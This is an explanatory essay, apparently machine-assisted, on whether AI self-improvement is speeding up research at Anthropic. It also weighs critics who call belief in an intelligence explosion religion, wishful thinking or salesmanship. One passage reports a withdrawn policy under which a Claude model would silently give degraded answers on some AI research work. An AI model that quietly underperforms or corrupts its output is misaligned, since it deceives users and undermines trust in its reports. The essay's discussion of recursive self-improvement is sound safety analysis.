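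Most of the programmers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date, so the slowdown doesn't show how current tools affect speed. Their overestimate of their own speed, by a factor of nearly 1.5, is more relevant. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their twelvefold gain would really be about eightfold, still far above twofold. Faulty self-assessment therefore probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

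The difference makes more sense if people are describing only the part of their work that AI speeds up. If a little over half of the work became twelve times as fast and the rest stayed the same, all of it together would take half as long. This is Amdahl's law again. In research, the unchanged part could include waiting for training runs, interpreting odd results and agreeing on what to do next.

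Anthropic has used staff surveys in its safety case too. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, such as its own tests of the model.

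The self-improvement loop depends most on the speed of research, which is the rate at which a company finds improvements with a given number of people and chips. Nobody measures this speed directly, and benchmark progress is only a rough substitute. If research became twice as productive just as discoveries became twice as hard to find, benchmark scores would rise at the same pace as before. Scores could also rise faster only because a company trained on more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power at Anthropic, so its result is better evidence about the speed of research than a benchmark trend usually is.

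### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure automation with its R&D Automation Index, which rates each kind of research work from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI does the work fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads," meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured.

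AI can lead a quarter of the work without speeding up research much. If its 26% share corresponded to working time and AI did that work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, assuming nothing else changed. Doubling the speed would therefore also require AI to help with the work that people still lead.

Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might bring it close to full automation by the end of that year. The rise since February makes this projection worth taking seriously, but it is based on a short period, and the first tasks to reach AL4 were presumably the easiest to hand over. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

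OpenAI has announced a goal but no comparable index. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that could advance deep learning by March 2028. METR assessed only Anthropic, so its assessment doesn't show whether OpenAI has sped up by a similar amount.

### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

None of these figures shows whether the acceleration could continue without more people and chips. For that, Cunningham and colleagues offer a condition that applies even while people still do part of the work:

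a + b × c > 1

Here a measures how past discoveries affect the speed of new ones. It is the percentage by which the rate of improvement changes when algorithms become 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from better AI. The same 1% gain also raises AI capabilities by c%, and each 1% rise in capabilities speeds up research by b%. The total, a + bc, must exceed 1 for the percentage growth rate to rise, because the algorithms are now 1% better and improvements must come more than 1% faster to outpace that gain.

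Suppose a is 0.2, b is 1 and c is 0.5. The total is 0.7, and progress slows unless the company adds people or chips. If AI became good enough at research to raise b to 2, the total would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate. Under the assumptions of the simpler growth equation with full automation, the condition for acceleration is the same as r being above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a 15% gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch index, compared with an actual gain of about 9%. Over ten points, a 15% gain compounds to a fourfold increase in productivity, while a 9% gain compounds to about a 2.4-fold increase. They also thought the gain per point had been increasing recently.

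METR's assessment supports that last claim and suggests that the 9% is more likely to be too low than too high for the newest models. It doesn't show whether the loop has reached 15%. The polls suggest that staff productivity doubled within a few months. If it did, and capabilities rose by less than five points in that time, the loop would be above 15%. But the polls are far too weak to support this calculation, and the 9% came from engineers' reported productivity, which carries the same risk of error.

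Better data could make the estimate more reliable. Besides a breakdown of research spending, Cunningham and his co-authors want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how much AI contributes to their research, such as the share of technical advances it produces. METR, where Cunningham works, saw Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency. If Anthropic published them, other economists could redo the estimate.

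The paper also warns that acceleration might be narrow. AI could become very good at finding optimisations that benchmarks reward without improving as much at other kinds of research or at useful work in the wider economy. METR's conclusion about well-specified tasks is compatible with either broad or narrow acceleration.

### Naam's doubts

The futurist and novelist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reached a much more sceptical conclusion about five weeks before METR published. He estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Naam links his chart of the loop's strength to their model, so he appears to disagree with them mainly about the data. He cites figures from OpenAI as evidence that the loop is weak.

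He also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that impressive AI statistics translate into much smaller gains in useful results. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, he says, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He found no signs of acceleration.

The November findings count most directly against that last claim, at least for Anthropic. If METR is right about both the doubling and its main cause, they also suggest that AI did more than maintain the pace there. Naam could answer that the low end of METR's range is close to no acceleration, and that one company's good year may not last. When he wrote, he did not have the unreleased models' scores, which changed the evidence most.

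The assessment supports Naam's argument about shrinking statistics fairly well, since staff felt twelve times as productive while the company's progress roughly doubled. His estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak also partly stands, because METR did not measure how much each gain in capability adds to research with people and chips held fixed. But he based that estimate on a period in which he saw no acceleration, so it now needs recalculating. He noted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be the next to do so.

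### Why twice as fast is not yet an explosion

At 1.9 times the old pace, a year's progress takes a little over six months, compared with about five weeks at the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

The doubling also happened while Anthropic was adding resources. METR found only that training compute had not begun to grow faster, not that it had stopped growing. No leading company has yet held its staff and chips fixed to test whether the acceleration sustains itself.

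The pace of progress could also double in a loop that is too weak to sustain itself. In the example where the total feedback is 0.7, suppose a new coding agent suddenly makes research twice as productive, which doubles the pace. If the company then adds no people or chips and gets no further help from automation, the pace falls back to its old level by the time algorithms have become ten times as efficient. For the first few months, this would look just like the beginning of an explosion.

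A second doubling would be far more revealing than the first. In the 17-month calculation, the pace doubles after about nine months and again within the next five. That calculation assumes full automation, so Anthropic shouldn't be expected to match its timetable, but a strong feedback loop would produce the same pattern of shrinking intervals. If Anthropic's pace reached four times the old rate well before October 2027, without faster growth in staff or chips, a one-off gain would be a much less convincing explanation. If the pace stayed near twice the old rate, the first doubling would look more like a one-off gain from a very good tool.

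METR considers further acceleration a significant risk because it found neither a bottleneck nor sharply diminishing returns. That finding concerns a company whose chip supply is still growing, so it doesn't contradict the argument that a fixed stock of chips would stop a software-driven explosion. Cunningham and colleagues note that shortages of power or capital, or slower growth in the wider economy, may eventually limit the supply of chips. If Anthropic's pace kept rising after its staff and stock of chips levelled off, that would be direct evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

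## The claim that belief in an explosion is a form of religion or salesmanship

METR and Naam disagree about what the data show. Other critics write mainly about the people who expect an explosion, comparing them with believers awaiting the end of the world or suspecting them of fearing death, seeking power or courting investors.

These charges differ in whether they concern a belief's origin, its function for the people who hold or promote it, its effects on everybody else, or its truth. Someone might expect house prices to rise because her parents always said they would. The expectation might comfort her because she owns a house, and lead her to borrow too much, but whether prices will rise is a separate question.

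### The pattern of an apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, makes the most detailed religious comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) names three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books, chiefly those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The table follows his fuller account of the parallels in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010).

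| | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make people forgetful, slow to learn and mortal |
| What brings the change | God, soon and according to plan | Technological evolution, soon and inevitably |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of supremely intelligent machines |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Human minds copied into machines |
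| The dead | Resurrection | Simulations close enough to count as the same people |

Belief in an explosion does resemble religion, and Kurzweil sometimes invites the comparison. Geraci notes that Kurzweil calls the work a "spiritual quest" and writes of the need for a new religion. The comparison fits other writers less well. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies.

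Geraci also claims that these beliefs result from the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. His main evidence is a contrast with Japan. Shinto allows spiritual power to reside in objects, and when robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. Geraci connects this tradition with the welcome that robots receive in Japanese public life, which doesn't depend on expecting an apocalypse. But Japan differs from the West in many other ways, and he says the research needs considerably more data. Similarities between the texts can't by themselves prove this origin, because almost any forecast of a sudden and enormous improvement will contain a poor present, a break and a better future. The pattern also isn't unique to AI. The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI* points out that the historian David Noble found religious hopes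 in much older Western technology.

Much of Geraci's 2010 article is about the influence of these ideas. In a survey he promoted through robotics websites, 30% of enthusiasts had read at least one of these books. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill, and a 2007 congressional report discussed the Singularity. More than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 places at Singularity University, a Californian school built around Kurzweil's ideas. This shows that the ideas spread, though people who read the books did not necessarily believe them. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed the claims before.

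He leaves the technical question alone, writing that the promises shape public debate "whether or not they are plausible". The *Kenyon Review*'s *About the "Singularity"* (2013) goes further and argues that anyone who asks whether the idea is true has misunderstood prophecy, which reveals what the people who make it think about human beings. That approach suits a novel, but an estimate of how many months software quality takes to double can be wrong, and a reader who treats the estimate as literature will never check whether it is.

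The comparison also covers much more than an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil fits the pattern best, but his forecasts rely on long-run trends in computing, and Yudkowsky criticised him for assuming that the same pace would continue after machines overtook the brain. Chan and colleagues describe a break that might come soon, but their calculation involves no new bodies or resurrection, and they think physical limits would eventually stop the acceleration. The theologian Cole-Turner (2012) addresses the explosion more directly, comparing it with the Rapture, when, in popular Christian belief, the faithful suddenly leave the earth.

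More recent writers extend the comparison with religion to forecasts of catastrophe. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) sees the old hope of escaping the body in present-day talk about AI. Thelot also places the prediction that a superintelligent machine would destroy humanity alongside a list of dates on which people have expected the world to end.

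### The wish to live forever

The science journalist John Horgan, who debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit as the token sceptic, thinks believers are drawn to the idea simply because they don't want to die. In *The Singularity Cult* (2025), he writes that believers are too smart to worship God, so they worship technology, hoping it will let them live forever.

Most of the evidence for this claim comes from Kurzweil. USC's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him telling an audience in 2024 that, by 2029, a diligent person would get back a full year of life for every year that passed. When someone asked whether anybody in the room would live for five hundred years, he said "Absolutely." He said that dying before 2029 "would be a setback", but that he would leave instructions for the robots of the future to sort through his belongings. He also hopes to resurrect his father. Kurzweil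 plainly wants to escape death, but his statements don't show whether that wish led to his forecast or was encouraged by it, and they reveal little about anyone else's motives.

In *Singularity Schtick*, a 2010 blog post for *Scientific American*, Horgan also wondered whether Kurzweil now repeated his forecasts to sell books, lectures and health supplements, though he had seemed "all too sincere" when they debated. A desperate wish to avoid death would give Kurzweil a reason to believe his forecasts, but he could use them to sell products without believing them.

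By 2025 Horgan had stopped treating the subject as a joke, because ChatGPT had surprised him and some of the world's richest men had taken up versions of the idea. Drawing on a book by the astrophysicist Adam Becker, he argues that these men want money and power, as the robber barons did, but also more brains, territory and life. One of his examples is a clip of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, calling "stasis" humanity's greatest problem. Bezos was explaining why people should move into space, so the clip is better evidence that he wants growth than that he believes in self-improving AI.

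Horgan also gives scientific reasons for his doubts. Kurzweil had argued that the brain's design must fit into the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, a level of complexity that engineers can handle. Horgan replied that researchers in neuroscience and genetics kept finding deeper complexity. This is a fair objection to building AI by copying the brain, though companies have since built language models without understanding how the brain works.

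Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, wrote in a *New York Times* article that computer scientists are as frightened by the human condition as anyone else, and look for "an answer to death". The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* (2010) reproduces part of the article. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), Lanier describes technical people who reject traditional religion, look for something more scientific, and then recreate the old superstitions. He says they expect an "end of days", after which a new being holds supreme power.

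Lanier's main concern is the harm this mythology does. Translation software, for example, learns from the work of millions of human translators and needs new examples every day because language keeps changing. Companies present the software as an independent intelligence and don't pay the translators. Lanier compares this with people building pyramids for a god when the real beneficiaries are an elite. His objection doesn't depend on whether AI could improve itself, and he says the problem is the mythology, "not the algorithms".

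Lanier does make one argument that bears on forecasts, which is that someone accelerating toward a goal cannot conclude that he will reach it soon unless he knows how far away it is. He was writing about attempts to understand the brain, but the point applies equally to any predicted date for superintelligence.

Neither Horgan nor Lanier offers a survey linking fear of death to expectations about AI. Fear of death also does not easily explain why some people believe an explosion would kill everyone. A wish to feel important might explain their belief better, since it is flattering to live at the decisive moment in history and be among the few who noticed, but that motive is just as hard to demonstrate.

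### Whether the belief rests on faith

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord (2011), of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, classify the grounds for believing in important things that nobody has seen. A believer might have a rationalist case, based on reasoning from premises, or an empiricist one, based on observation. The Bringsjords find neither for the Singularity, and conclude that its believers are fideists, people who believe on faith. This charge doesn't depend on anyone's private feelings.

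This charge is about the quality of the evidence, so it is much closer to the technical question than talk of cults is. But the Bringsjords do not conclude that the Singularity won't happen.

Part of the case is an objection to Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI. Human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can, in which case ordinary computers would never match them. If this is even possible, the premise isn't certain, but it can still have good support, which is usually the most anyone can ask of a premise about the future. Vinge replied similarly that pure reasoning is of little use outside mathematics and that decisive experiments on future technology are rarely available, so planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

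A commenter under the LessWrong post *[LINK] Charlie Stross* found the word "fideist" awkward. The Bringsjords set out to debunk arguments for the Singularity, so its believers evidently have arguments. If those arguments are bad, the belief may be unjustified, but that doesn't make it faith.

Thorstad makes the same criticism without the religious label, calling the growth claim "undersupported". This version is more useful because proponents can respond by providing the missing support, as some have tried to do since 2011. Someone who expects an explosion because of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, or METR's assessment of Anthropic, may be overconfident but is relying on observation.

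### Eugenics and the concentration of power

The political charge applies more widely, to the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. The web page *The TESCREAL Bundle* is about how AGI became a dominant goal and why people pursue it. It comes from DAIR, the research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and introduces a 2024 paper of the same name by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres.

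Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of this effort come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. The acronym "TESCREAL" combines the initials of seven movements, including transhumanism, which hopes to overcome human limits through technology; singularitarianism, which looks forward to the Singularity; and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future.

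The evidence for this origin is historical. According to Globaia's simplified guide to the paper, the word "transhumanism" dates from 1957 in its modern sense, and Julian Huxley, an early champion of the idea, was a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that the paper separates two waves of eugenics. Eugenicists in the first wave tried to control who had children, and those in the second hope to redesign people with new technology.

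Gebru and Torres also say that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the systems it produces harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They say the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

Investigators can document harms of this kind without taking any view of an explosion. The line of descent from eugenics is harder to connect with the explosion argument. Globaia adds that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies. A movement can still influence engineers who know nothing of its history, for instance through funding or hiring, but showing this would take evidence about that funding or hiring. The argument borrows little from eugenics. Good's four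 steps do assume that one mind can outrank another, which a critic of eugenics might well question, but Chalmers showed that the argument can be made in terms of programming ability alone.

### What there is to sell

The charge of salesmanship now involves much more money than Kurzweil's books and supplements could bring in. On 17 November 2026, a day or two before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading, Salvaggio discussed the new excitement about self-improvement alongside the company's hope of a $1.4 trillion valuation. He called the explosion one of the promises of the AI boom, adding that "boom" was the key word. He also said that METR had close ties to the industry and that Anthropic had commissioned METR's assessment, although the group takes no payment from AI companies.

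Salvaggio lets readers draw the commercial inference for themselves. His explicit argument is the technical one about sealed loops and checkable answers.

*RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) quotes the analyst Michael Spencer as saying that the latest batch of huge early funding rounds went to start-ups working on recursive self-improvement (RSI). This could be because talk of an explosion attracts capital, or because investors looked at recent progress and reached their own conclusions. The article also quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who found in Anthropic's account "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

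A company can also use the prospect of an explosion to justify restricting other people's research, whether or not it sincerely fears one. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, it announced safeguards that would quietly make the model less effective at certain AI development work, and cited recursive self-improvement as the reason. It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The software developer Simon Willison objected to a model that silently corrupted its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals. Anthropic withdrew the policy after the objections.

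Becker, whose book Horgan draws on, gives even less weight to whether believers are sincere. According to Religion News Service, he argues that people who predict destruction by superintelligence serve the same interests as those who expect it to solve every problem. In his view, even an honest warning makes the technology seem more powerful, which helps the companies that sell it.

Commercial motives cannot explain where the explosion argument came from. Good published it in 1965 and Solomonoff added a timetable in 1985, long before any company could use it to raise money. Commercial motives might explain why the argument is so prominent now.

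Anthropic's record is hard to read as simple promotion. METR thought the company's public risk report in August understated the speed-up, whereas a company that wanted only to excite investors would have exaggerated it. But Anthropic also had a safety threshold to consider, so self-interest could explain either an exaggeration or an understatement. Comparing what the company tells investors, regulators and its own staff about the same figures would give better evidence of its motives than the timing of a share sale.

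### Apocalyptic thinking as a bias to correct

In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008), the sociologist James Hughes accepts much of the comparison to religion but draws a practical lesson from it. He was a director of the World Transhumanist Association, so he was partly examining his own side.

Hughes starts from Aaron Wildavsky's 1987 proposal that cultural outlooks such as egalitarianism and individualism affect how people judge the risks of technology. Later studies supported this, but most dealt with relatively mundane risks, such as handguns, nuclear power and genetically modified food. Hughes argues that deeper habits of mind, which he calls millennial, utopian or apocalyptic, affect how people think about the survival of the species.

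*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in CDAMM, a reference work on apocalyptic movements, contrasts the expectation that people will use technology to bring about a golden age with the expectation that the same technology will wipe them out. Hughes thinks these ways of thinking lead people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks and to become fatalistic about reducing them. In a later article, Hughes lists "Singularitarian millennialism" as one strand of transhumanism and considers how movements that believe humanity's future is at stake might turn violent.

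He does not treat any of this as a reason to dismiss the risks. In the abstract of his 2008 chapter, he notes that critics sometimes dismiss the popular discussion as "millennial hysteria". He suggests that people who know about their apocalyptic habits can separate a grounded assessment from its "psycho-cultural baggage".

In the 17-month calculation, for example, a forecaster who longs for a transformed world may be drawn to the shorter of the two published estimates for the first doubling of software quality, while one who finds the subject embarrassing may prefer the longer, which delays the tenfold pace by about a year. Forecasters who notice this bias can report both results, or let someone with the opposite hopes choose the starting figures. Fatalism is harder to correct this way, because a person who thinks the outcome is settled has little reason to look for a better estimate.

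## Whether believers' motives bear on whether the claim is true

A large training run takes about three months whether the engineers hope to live forever, fear extinction or want their shares to rise. Similarly, whether the returns to research effort, r, are above 1 does not depend on how sincerely people believe in an explosion or how foolish their reasons are.

Belief in an explosion can affect the self-improvement loop in one way, by leading investors to pay for more chips and researchers. Their spending may bring fully automated research forward by years, but it doesn't make discoveries any easier to find.

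### The reply to the charge of religion

Defenders of the idea have long responded to comparisons with religion by asking critics to discuss the machines instead. In the 2007 blog exchange *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy*, one defender went through a list of complaints, including that talk of an intelligence explosion was "transcendentalizing", and replied that analyzing the substance seemed unavoidable. The defender also said the substance was far better supported than religious claims, but that is a separate assertion and needs its own evidence.

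Horgan introduced his interview with Yudkowsky, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, by comparing him with the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. He later asked Yudkowsky why it was wrong to call the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky answered, "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." He said that some people will be escapist whatever the facts about algorithms, so finding escapists among the believers is not strong evidence about whether k, the number of further improvements each improvement leads to, is above 1.

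Yudkowsky compared the question of an intelligence explosion to whether there are goblins in the closet. He thinks the rational thing is to open the closet and look, though many people think it is rational to disbelieve in goblins because only foolish people believe in them. Nobody could yet observe a self-improving AI, so he suggested looking for indirect signs. For example, if people could not push AI past the human level because they are human themselves, work on chess programs should have started to yield much less once the programs passed the best players, and it did not. This is fair evidence against a ceiling at human ability, but much weaker evidence for an explosion, because people supplied the research that improved the chess programs.

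Yudkowsky had in mind the mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by where the belief in it came from. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, illustrates it with Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Some people have suggested that the disease was the source of his views on alienation. Even if it was, a critic of those views still has to find a flaw in the reasons Marx gave for them.

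The writer C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism", after an imaginary boy called Ezekiel Bulver, for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining why he holds his belief. To find out whether a man's belief that he has a healthy bank balance is wishful thinking, Lewis advised working through the sums.

Yudkowsky added that forecasting by psychoanalysis "never works". That goes too far, since he himself had made a reasonable argument from the origin of a belief earlier in the interview. Mormons learn to expect a burning sensation in the heart as a sign that the Book of Mormon is true. Yudkowsky points out that people who expect such a sensation may well feel it even if the book is false, so the sensation is far too weak to support the belief.

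### When the origin of a belief undermines it

Someone who makes a debunking argument claims that a belief is unjustified because whatever caused it would have done so even if it were false. Kahane divides such arguments into two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds the belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't respond to the truth. Choosing a belief by tossing a coin is off track, and so is the affection of a mother who would admire her son whatever he did. A person who learns that her belief came from such a process should give it up unless she has other grounds for it.

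The epistemic premise is easy to defend for an intelligence explosion, because a person's fear of death does not depend on how many experiments a discovery needs.

The causal premise is much harder to establish, because all beliefs have causes, and many have nothing to do with the truth. Kahane suggests that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a more gifted musician, but this is no objection to the theory of relativity. A debunker has to show that the motive explains the belief so fully that evidence had no part in it. Kurzweil's wish to escape death may have led him to study trends in computing. If the trends convinced him, the wish explains only why he studied them. If he picked the trends that gave the answer he wanted, the debunking argument succeeds against him.

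Sometimes the explanation of a belief is also its justification. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of someone who believes that a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby is named Owen. The memory causes the belief and is a good reason for it. Similarly, a critic might say that a researcher expects an intelligence explosion only because she works at Anthropic. This could mean that her salary persuaded her, or that the company's unpublished results did.

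Kahane stresses that even a successful debunking argument can show only that someone is not justified in believing a claim, not that the claim is false. Someone else may hold the same belief for better reasons.

### How far a discredited witness moves the odds

Suppose a reader has checked the published arguments and puts the odds of an intelligence explosion at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A researcher at an AI company then tells her that he expects one. She thinks people in his position are twice as likely to say so if an explosion is coming as they are if it isn't. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising odds in light of evidence, she should double her odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

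She then learns that the researcher owns a large block of the company's shares and would have said the same thing in either case. His statement no longer helps her tell the two cases apart, so her odds return to 1 to 4. They don't fall lower, because she had reached that figure without him.

Usually a motive is only a possible explanation of what someone says. Suppose a researcher who follows the evidence has an 80% chance of predicting an intelligence explosion if one is coming and a 40% chance if one isn't, while a researcher who follows his interests always predicts one. The table shows how a reader's estimate of the chance of an explosion depends on how likely she thinks it is that the researcher followed his interests.

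| Chance that he went by his interests | How many times as likely his statement is if the claim is true | Her probability of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 28% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 24% |
| 75% | 1.1 | 22% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 20% |

To bring her below 20%, a critic would need evidence that is more likely if the claim is false. A company's silence could be such evidence if the company had every reason to publish proof of an acceleration and no reason to hide it. Anthropic's redactions are poor evidence of this kind, because the company has commercial reasons to keep the details secret even if they are impressive.

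Motives can also make a statement more convincing. If a young academic says an intelligence explosion is plausible even though she expects colleagues to laugh at her for it, listeners have less reason to suspect she said it for her own benefit.

Shared influences matter most when many people agree. If the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 4 and each researcher's statement doubles them, ten researchers who reached the same view independently would multiply the odds by 1,024, raising them to 256 to 1. If nine of the ten had adopted their view from the tenth, all ten statements would be worth about as much as one, and the odds would rise only to about 1 to 2.

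### What a reader has to take on trust

The reader in the example cared about the researcher's shares because she couldn't check what he told her. Readers also can't check a date or probability that a forecaster produces by feel, so the forecaster's motives matter there too. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) lists Good's 1962 forecast, and one of Armstrong's own, among those based simply on the predictor's feelings.

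Expert intuition is most reliable in repetitive tasks where people soon find out whether they were right. Forecasters of human-level AI have had no such feedback, so even a disinterested expert's intuition deserves little weight. The lack of feedback also means that nothing corrects a wishful forecaster. Forecasts over shorter periods are easier to correct. Greenblatt, for instance, expected a speed-up factor of at most 1.3 this year, and METR estimated it at about two before the year ended.

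Self-reported figures warrant similar caution when outsiders can't see the records behind them, as with Anthropic's staff polls and its ratings of its own automation. METR's conclusions from evidence that Anthropic later removed warrant less caution, because outside researchers had examined that evidence.

Accurate figures can still mislead if an interested party selects them. Ballantyne (2015) notes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that a wise juror knows a lawyer will look for experts who support her side. The juror may discount even an honest expert's testimony, since the lawyer would not have called him if he didn't support her side. Suppose a company tracks 20 measures of progress, and each has a one-in-ten chance of showing an acceleration by luck. On average, two will. If the company publishes only those two, its readers will be badly misinformed even though both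 numbers are correct. It could avoid this by naming its measures in advance and reporting all of them.

Readers don't need to trust whoever produced a derivation they can follow or a dataset they can download. Anyone can redo the algebra that puts the threshold at an r of 1 or recount the papers in OpenAlex. Armstrong and Sotala usefully suggest asking whether a non-expert's prediction would seem more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, but the algebra is equally valid whoever presents it.

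Motives can influence the assumptions in a calculation, but when the assumptions are public, a suspicious reader can vary them and see how much the result changes.

### Whether forecasters expect AI just in time to save them

Most claims about believers' hidden motives come without data, but researchers have tested one. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed the "Maes–Garreau law", according to which people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just before they die. For AI, this would mean that forecasters expect AI to arrive in time to save them, which Armstrong and Sotala call a "Rapture of the Nerds".

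The two researchers had a database of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. For 55 of them, they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the gaps between the predicted dates and the expected deaths had been spread evenly over 50 years, 20% would have fallen within that ten-year window by chance.

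AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a second test on a later version of the same data. Under the law, the predicted wait for AI should fall steeply with age. A 30-year-old who expected to live to 80 would put AI about 50 years away, and a 70-year-old would put it about ten years away. But the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, where −1 would be a perfect fit and zero would mean no relationship.

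These results count against the idea that fear of death determines when people expect human-level AI, but they don't rule out every form of wishful thinking. A person who wants AI to save her would be satisfied by any date before her death, so she might predict one well before it. Human-level AI would not by itself save anyone, but mind uploading might, and AI Impacts thinks the law could still hold for predictions about uploading. Pattie Maes, the MIT researcher the law is named after, reportedly found that people who had publicly predicted uploading all expected it around the time they turned 70, but nobody kept her data. Neither test covers beliefs about whether an explosion would follow human-level AI.

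Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. Forecasters may favor this range because it is soon enough to make their work seem relevant and late enough that nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. But the pattern could also come from an innocent habit of saying "in about twenty years" when one has no idea.

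Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this result came from a misread spreadsheet. They thought one column identified experts, but it recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so several people, including Kurzweil and Good, counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake. Armstrong then compared four groups of predictors, but warned that the data were very sparse.

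| Predictors | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Grace found the error because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. They worked at two institutes concerned with the dangers of AI, but knowing where they worked would not have helped anyone find the mislabelled column.

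People who were trying to build AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more, been swayed by hope, or chosen the work because they already thought it would succeed.

### Why company researchers and academics disagree

The same three explanations apply to a more recent disagreement. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, and nine academics. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth.

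Sixteen interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the premise that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

Some interviewees thought the companies' staff had better evidence. A former company researcher said that people inside had watched argument after argument against rapid progress turn out to be false. Others said the companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do because they depend on investors. Several company researchers also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies.

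Academics have incentives too. A professor told the interviewers that in universities, people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A doctoral student said that anyone who raises the subject there risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One company researcher thought academics avoided it for fear of losing funding, though that is an outsider's view.

The interviews can't show how much of the difference comes from evidence, incentives or recruitment, because each would produce roughly the same pattern. Four interviewees had left the companies, so they had seen the work from inside and no longer drew the salary. But four people are too few to settle the question, their views were mixed, and some may have left because of their doubts. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people for forecasts before they join a company, soon afterwards and again after they leave.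 If their estimates rose before they had seen anything new, social pressure or money would be the more likely cause.

Field and colleagues do not claim to have measured the opinion of the whole field. They invited 182 people, and 14% agreed to take part. They found ten of the 25 participants through referrals and professional contacts. A single author developed the categories for the analysis. The researchers used Claude, made by one of the companies in question, to sort participants' positions for the charts.

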